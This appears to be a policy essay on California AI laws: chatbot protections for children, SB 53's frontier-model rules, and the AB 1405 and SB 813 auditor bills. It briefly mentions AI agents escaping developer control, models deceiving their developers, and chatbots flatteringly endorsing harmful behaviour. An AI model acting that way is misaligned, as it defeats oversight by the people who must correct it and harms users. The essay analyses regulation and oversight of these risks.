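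From 2027, phones and computers will send apps a signal that puts the user in one of four age brackets. If the signal doesn't establish a user's age, as often happens in a web browser, the operator must use the age-assurance standard in the state's social media law. The Attorney General's proposed rules for that law would allow facial age estimation and government identification, but not a user's own statement of age. An operator can avoid age checks by giving every user the protections for children.

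Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risk of physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The duty would not cover a chatbot that never changes, but this gap matters little because developers update their models often.

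By default, the chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications, and a child can use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. For users aged 16 and 17, memory can be on by default if the operator has effective safeguards.

Operators may not sell children's personal information or use what a child reveals in conversation to target advertisements. They may still show labelled advertisements based on the child's age, approximate location, device and interest in a product during that session. For example, an operator can show a girl an advertisement for running shoes if she asks about them, but it can't use her worries about her weight to advertise a diet plan to her.

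An independent auditor must check compliance every two years. The operator sends a summary to the Attorney General and publishes a shorter one. The Attorney General can demand the full report for cause. Each operator must give the public a way to report incidents.

Under the law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over failures in crisis response, default limits, AI notices and measures against harmful outputs. They can't sue under this law over a missing audit or a faulty age check. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to "serious emotional distress". The law doesn't block other legal claims, such as those in the Raines' lawsuit.

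### A 15-year-old in crisis

Suppose that in late 2027 a 15-year-old girl tells a general assistant on her phone that she means to kill herself that night. The phone has identified her as aged 13 to 15, so the assistant's operator must refer her to a crisis service. If the operator determines that the threat is credible and imminent, it must also notify a parent whose account is linked to hers, connect her directly to a helpline such as 988, the national crisis line, or do both.

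*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes this as a requirement to alert parents, but the statute lets the company offer the girl the helpline without telling her mother, even if her mother has a linked account. If the company does notify her mother, it must tell the girl, and it can't notify her mother if doing so would put the girl at risk of serious harm.

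If a child seriously harms herself and the company knows that her conversations with its chatbot led to the harm, the company must notify a parent if practicable. It must also preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years, which would give her family evidence that might otherwise disappear.

The outcome depends heavily on detection, because the operator must alert a parent or connect her to a helpline only when it "determines" that the threat is real. A company with poor detection would make fewer such determinations, although it could still face a claim that its crisis protocol was inadequate. The one-hour limit is also a problem, since the law makes no exception for a child who reaches it in the middle of a crisis. A sensible operator would keep the helpline available after the chat stops. If her father set up the phone as his own, the signal may identify her as an adult,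 and she could miss these protections altogether.

### Arguments over the law

Bauer-Kahan argues that the danger comes from the products' design. In April 2026 she said that Adam Raine's death "is not an edge case; it is a warning" and that companies design these platforms to create dependency. There is evidence that they at least have an incentive to do so. In a 2026 study that the committee's staff cited, Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots endorsed harmful, deceptive or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did, and that users trusted the flattering systems more. This doesn't prove that any company set out to make children dependent.

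Some of her figures are less reliable. After the veto, she referred to more than 150 families who had lost a child "encouraged by companion AI" in her office's *Governor Newsom Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation*. Soon afterwards, she attributed a similar number of deaths to social media and AI together in her office's *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). The second claim is more plausible, since AB 1064's supporters had described the deaths of Raine and a Florida boy, Sewell Setzer III, as the first known cases of their kind.

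The free-speech objection is that a state can't dictate what a chatbot may say. American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, warned that the July text's ban on excessive sycophancy was vague enough to invite censorship and might violate the First Amendment. The committee's staff replied that a machine has no speech rights of its own, and noted that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the Setzer family's lawsuit on First Amendment grounds. They also said that an adult who said most of the banned things to a child would get into legal trouble. This is true of encouraging suicide, but flattering a child too much is legal. The clauses on flattery and emotional reliance are therefore the most open to a challenge, though the rest of the law could stand if a court struck them down.

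Age checks affect adults' privacy as well as children's. A face scan or a passport reveals much more than an age bracket, and people tell chatbots things that they would not want attached to their name. The law lets operators treat everyone as a child instead, but adults would then face the two-hour limit until the operator knew their age, so most large operators will presumably check.

The objection that students would lose useful tools was strongest against AB 1064, which opponents said would take away tutoring and translation software. In *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, Bauer-Kahan's office replied that the bill was not aimed at learning. Adam's Law keeps those tools available, but its time limits cover homework as well as companionship. TechNet gave the example of a 17-year-old using a general-purpose assistant for school. A parent can lift the limit, but this does little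 for students whose parents never link an account.

Parental notice draws objections both for going too far and for not going far enough. A teenager who expects the company to tell her parents may stop confiding in the chatbot, and a parent may be the cause of the crisis. The exception for serious harm addresses the second danger before an attempt, but the duty to notify a parent after serious self-harm has no such exception. On the other hand, a parent may reasonably ask why a company that believes a child is about to die can choose not to notify the parents. The helpline option is necessary for children without a safe or linked parent, but requiring both the helpline and parental notice would have protected other children better.

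### Three related bills

Newsom signed two other Bauer-Kahan bills on the day of the veto. AB 56 requires social media platforms to show users under 18 a ten-second mental health warning when they first log on, then a 30-second warning after three hours of use and hourly after that. AB 621 targets "nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people. It extends liability to those who knowingly help make or distribute such images and allows civil relief of up to $250,000 per action, according to the governor's office in *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children online* (2025). AB 1705, the RECLAIM Act of 2026, would let a woman or girl take legal action against a platform that allows users to upload and distribute sexual material depicting her without her consent. The Assembly passed it 72–0 and sent it to the Senate, Livermore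 Chamber reported in June.

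## Frontier AI: safety rules, independent audits and oversight

Adam's Law requires chatbot operators to hire outside auditors starting in 2029. California has no similar rule for companies whose models could help cause a catastrophe, although Bauer-Kahan's committee voted for one in 2025. The two audit laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 regulate the auditors who would do this work but do not require frontier developers to hire them.

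### What SB 53 covers

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data for many uses. The strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

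A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

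This definition excludes software that wrongly rejects 100,000 tenants, because the harm comes from 100,000 separate decisions. It also excludes a chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicide, even if the chatbot runs on a frontier model.

A small model trained only on biological data could help someone make a pathogen and still fall below the computing threshold. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) that escapes from its developer's test system is a harder case. Escape from control is on the list of dangerous conduct, but a developer generally has to report a loss of control to the state only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state may therefore never learn of an escape that hurts nobody, even though knowing about it could help prevent a worse one. When a report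 is required, the developer has 15 days to submit it, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against critical harms and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have created a state body to oversee them. Bauer-Kahan's committee approved the bill in June 2024, and Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), he objected that focusing on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later, because it also selects models by computing power. The main difference is that SB 53 requires much less of developers.

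The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts that, after the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models. Their March 2025 draft report recommended transparency and third-party auditing. It also argued that governments often have to make policy under uncertainty, using evidence of emerging risks as well as present ones. This answers the known-harms argument well, at least for harms so severe that even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

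SB 53 came before Bauer-Kahan's committee on 16 July 2025, after passing the Senate 37–0. The bill covered a public computing cluster, foundation models and whistleblowers (Bennett, 2025, *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*). The committee added requirements, including third-party audits, and approved the bill 9–0 over renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Bauer-Kahan said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would have to publish and follow them.

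Under that version, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own protocol. The auditor would have had access to any materials it reasonably needed, and the Attorney General would have received the results. The audits would have exposed a developer that broke its protocol, but a developer could have passed by following a weak one.

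The Assembly then amended SB 53 so heavily on the floor that its rules sent the bill back to committee, as Bauer-Kahan explained when she opened the second hearing on 11 September (CalMatters transcript). The audits, the committee's most important addition, were dropped during negotiations. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

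### How the two audit bills came together

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in February 2025 to prepare for laws that would require AI audits. She compared these audits to financial audits, which reduce risk in capital markets by having an outsider check a company's claims. Her committee approved the bill 11–1 and the Assembly passed it 62–4, but the Senate Appropriations Committee held it on the suspense file that August.

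The 2025 version of McNerney's SB 813 would have let private bodies designated by the Attorney General certify AI models as safe. If someone sued a developer over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Later versions dropped this protection and proposed a state commission on AI standards (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

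Bauer-Kahan and McNerney linked their bills in June 2026. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would create the registry of auditors, the commission in McNerney's SB 813 would write the standards, and SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 became law. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, wrote to Bauer-Kahan on 22 June to support them as companion bills.

On 1 July, SB 813 came before Bauer-Kahan's committee. Its proposed amendments, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), would have:

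- given the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each to the seven-member commission, after the advocacy group Encode objected to the governor's control over it
- replaced the president of the state accountancy board with a practising accountant
- required the commission to consider whether a verification organization had competent staff and could manage conflicts of interest
- told the commission to use existing auditing standards where practicable
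- made an audit relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI

The California Chamber of Commerce objected on a more basic level that no seven people could know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. Staff suggested giving the commission more support or having working groups draft the standards. By the end of August the legislature had removed the commission and given its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. It kept the working groups, the conflict-of-interest rules and the provision on lawsuits.

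Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. The enacted SB 813 no longer depends on AB 1405, though the two still share much of their vocabulary.

| | AI auditor (AB 1405) | Independent verification organization (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Check the controls a company needs to comply with state law | Assess the risks of an AI model or system and identify how to measure them |
| How to qualify | Register, pay a fee and disclose methods | Show the state expertise and independence |
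| State's deadline | Registry by 1 January 2029 | Designation rules by 1 January 2028 |
| Must a company hire one? | Only if another law requires an audit | No |

An AI auditor might check whether a developer has followed its published framework, while an independent verification organization (IVO) could assess whether the framework is good enough. This makes the IVO's work more useful for guarding against catastrophe. However, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a clause under which the act does not require any developer to engage an IVO or undergo an audit.

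AB 1405 doesn't require audits either, but from 2029 nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with state AI law without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to keep their records for ten years and to give the audited company a signed report. The report must describe the results, possible remedies for any deficiencies, and the audit's limits, including any evidence or access the auditor lacked. Disclosing these limits is valuable because a clean result means little if the developer withheld its most capable model. But the act requires auditors to give the report only to the company, so the public and the state will see it only if another law requires it.

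Adam's Law is the obvious source of work for registered auditors, but AB 1405 does not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" audits under other laws that become operative before AB 1405 does. A chatbot operator might argue that this provision exempts its auditor from the registry.

### An auditor who used to work for the developer

Suppose an engineer who ran safety tests for a frontier developer leaves in March 2029 and joins a registered auditing firm. In September the developer hires that firm to check its own compliance with SB 53.

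AB 1405 bars an audit firm from assigning anyone to an audit whom the audited company employed during the previous 12 months in a position with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. That person's colleagues can still do the work, provided that the firm has no interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

The 12-month rule would not apply if the safety engineer had worked on the developer's payroll software instead, or if the audit began in April 2030. In that later audit, she might check tests she had designed herself. A separate rule forbids auditors to evaluate their own work, but the "auditor" can be a firm, and her old tests are arguably not the firm's work. If she practised alone, she would be the auditor, and this second rule would exclude her however long ago she left the developer.

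The act is weaker on auditors who go to work for the company they audited. An individual may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit, but she can accept one the day after it ends. Earlier versions made auditors wait 12 months. Amendments on 25 August 2026 removed that rule, which is unfortunate, because an auditor who hopes to work for a developer next month has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Federal law on auditing company accounts is stricter. If a member of the audit team becomes the company's chief financial officer, for example, the audit firm generally can't audit that company for a year.

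The same amendments deleted the confidentiality rule, which had limited when auditors could disclose a company's secrets. Companies can include confidentiality terms in the contract, but the registry law no longer guarantees confidentiality. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of the act's main rules on independence and reports.

The whistleblower protection covers an auditor's employees who tell the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the registry that the auditor is breaking the act, but not those who report only that the developer's model is dangerous.

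### The hearing of October 2026

Frontier AI took up more of the committee's attention in 2026, even when the committee had no bill on it to consider. On 10 August it held a joint hearing with the Assembly's cybersecurity committee. The privacy committee's background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described a race between people who use AI to find and repair software weaknesses and people who use it to exploit them.

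On 27 October the committee held an oversight hearing on the results of SB 53. Members questioned AI company executives and outside experts about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Bauer-Kahan said it "isn't acceptable" to let companies put such models "into the wild, and then accept the consequences". She promised that when the legislature returned, her caucus would work on a package of bills "that is comprehensive in its protection of our communities".

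Her complaint identifies a gap in SB 53. A developer must publish its framework and report certain incidents, but it can release a model based on its own tests, without anyone's permission. Anthropic had written to Newsom earlier that month to argue that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. That power would address the gap more directly than another published document would.

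Bauer-Kahan's position on frontier AI had changed in substance as well as urgency. In December 2023, her examples of harm did not include frontier AI. In July 2025, she defended a bill that would have companies write their own safety rules. By October 2026, she objected to a system that lets companies release models and leaves the public to live with the results. Her committee had already tried to add outside audits to SB 53, so the change was not sudden.

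Bauer-Kahan's reasoning changed less than her conclusions. The committee was responding to losses of control that had already happened, which made them known harms by 2026. She had not necessarily accepted that the state should act against a danger before any incident reveals it. The bills she writes in 2027 will be better evidence of whether she accepts this than a few sentences at a hearing.

### The argument for outside checks

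The case for outside checks rests on two claims. The first is that some harms are too large to put right afterwards, which is hard to deny of a released pathogen. The second is that outsiders can't tell from a model's answers whether its developer has taken enough care, because the company holds the test results and controls access to the model. Committee staff made a similar point about ordinary algorithms in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). They argued that anyone can check a calculator's sums, but it is nearly impossible to work out from the results alone how a college's software weighed an applicant's essay against her grades.

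Another premise of the argument is that developers tend to judge their own work generously. Staff gave the example of American Airlines, whose booking system put its own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president openly defended this to Congress as the competitive reason for building the system. Even a less brazen company will accept a reassuring test result more easily than a worrying one when it is in a hurry to release an AI model.

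These premises support a check by somebody other than the developer, but not necessarily by a private auditor. Supporters add that the state has too little money and expertise to do this itself. This is true at present, but it means relying on auditors whom the developer chooses and pays. Bauer-Kahan's comparison with financial audits supports the idea but also shows its risk, because Enron's auditor approved its accounts for years while earning large fees from the company. SB 813 forbids an IVO to accept a fee that depends on its findings, but it can't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient IVO the next time. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would address this problem better than either California law.

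The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argued that AI auditing lacks common standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. Committee staff replied that auditing firms already existed, largely because New York City requires audits of hiring software. Those firms are weak evidence that frontier AI can be audited, since testing hiring software for bias is very different from testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Staff also replied, more convincingly, that developers' own tests are no more standardised. AB 1405 supplies some of what the critics said was missing, though it requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where "appropriate standards are available".

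The registry may make the shortage of auditors worse. Before the final amendments, the Government Operations Agency estimated that the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year.

Another objection is that voluntary review will miss the companies that most need it, because a careless developer can decline review by an IVO and release its model anyway. The earlier version of SB 813 gave companies a strong reason to take part by offering them protection in court, but that protection could have made it harder for victims to win compensation. The enacted law gives developers much less reason to volunteer. Its supporters can argue that the state needs competent auditors before it can require audits. This justifies a short delay, but the registry is not due until 2029, and the legislature could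 at least have set a date for mandatory audits to begin.

Other governments have moved faster towards compulsory checks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois with California and New York among the states that have enacted frontier AI laws. The Illinois bill largely followed SB 53 but required large developers to undergo annual independent audits, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also called for a power to block models that failed to meet high safety standards.

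TechNet warned that California's standards could conflict with similar schemes in Ohio and Connecticut. This objection is stronger for frontier AI than for tenant screening, because developers release the same model nationwide and a catastrophe would not be confined to one state. A draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would address much of this concern. Under the bill, a national centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to retain one to check their compliance and risk controls.

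But Congress had not passed such a law, and McDaniel reported in September that one might not come quickly (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). The White House preferred a hands-off approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney gave federal inaction as a reason for his act, saying in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks. As with AB 1018, this inaction weakens the case for waiting. California's experience may also help shape a national law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how the state implements SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

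### The first bills of the new session

The session that opened on 7 December 2026 began with proposals much stronger than SB 53. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require emergency plans for shutting down unsafe systems. The ban would go well beyond an audit, because it would stop a kind of development that SB 53 only requires companies to manage.

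The Assure Act would put third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. An auditor inside the company could notice problems before a release, in time to prevent harm. But she would also work alongside the people she is supposed to criticise, so rules on her pay and her next job would matter even more than under AB 1405.

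It is unclear whether Bauer-Kahan is an author of either proposal. Senators introduced the package that KTVU describes, but an Assembly member can join a Senate bill as an author, as she did with Adam's Law. If the package passes the Senate, it will probably come before the Privacy Committee in the summer of 2027.
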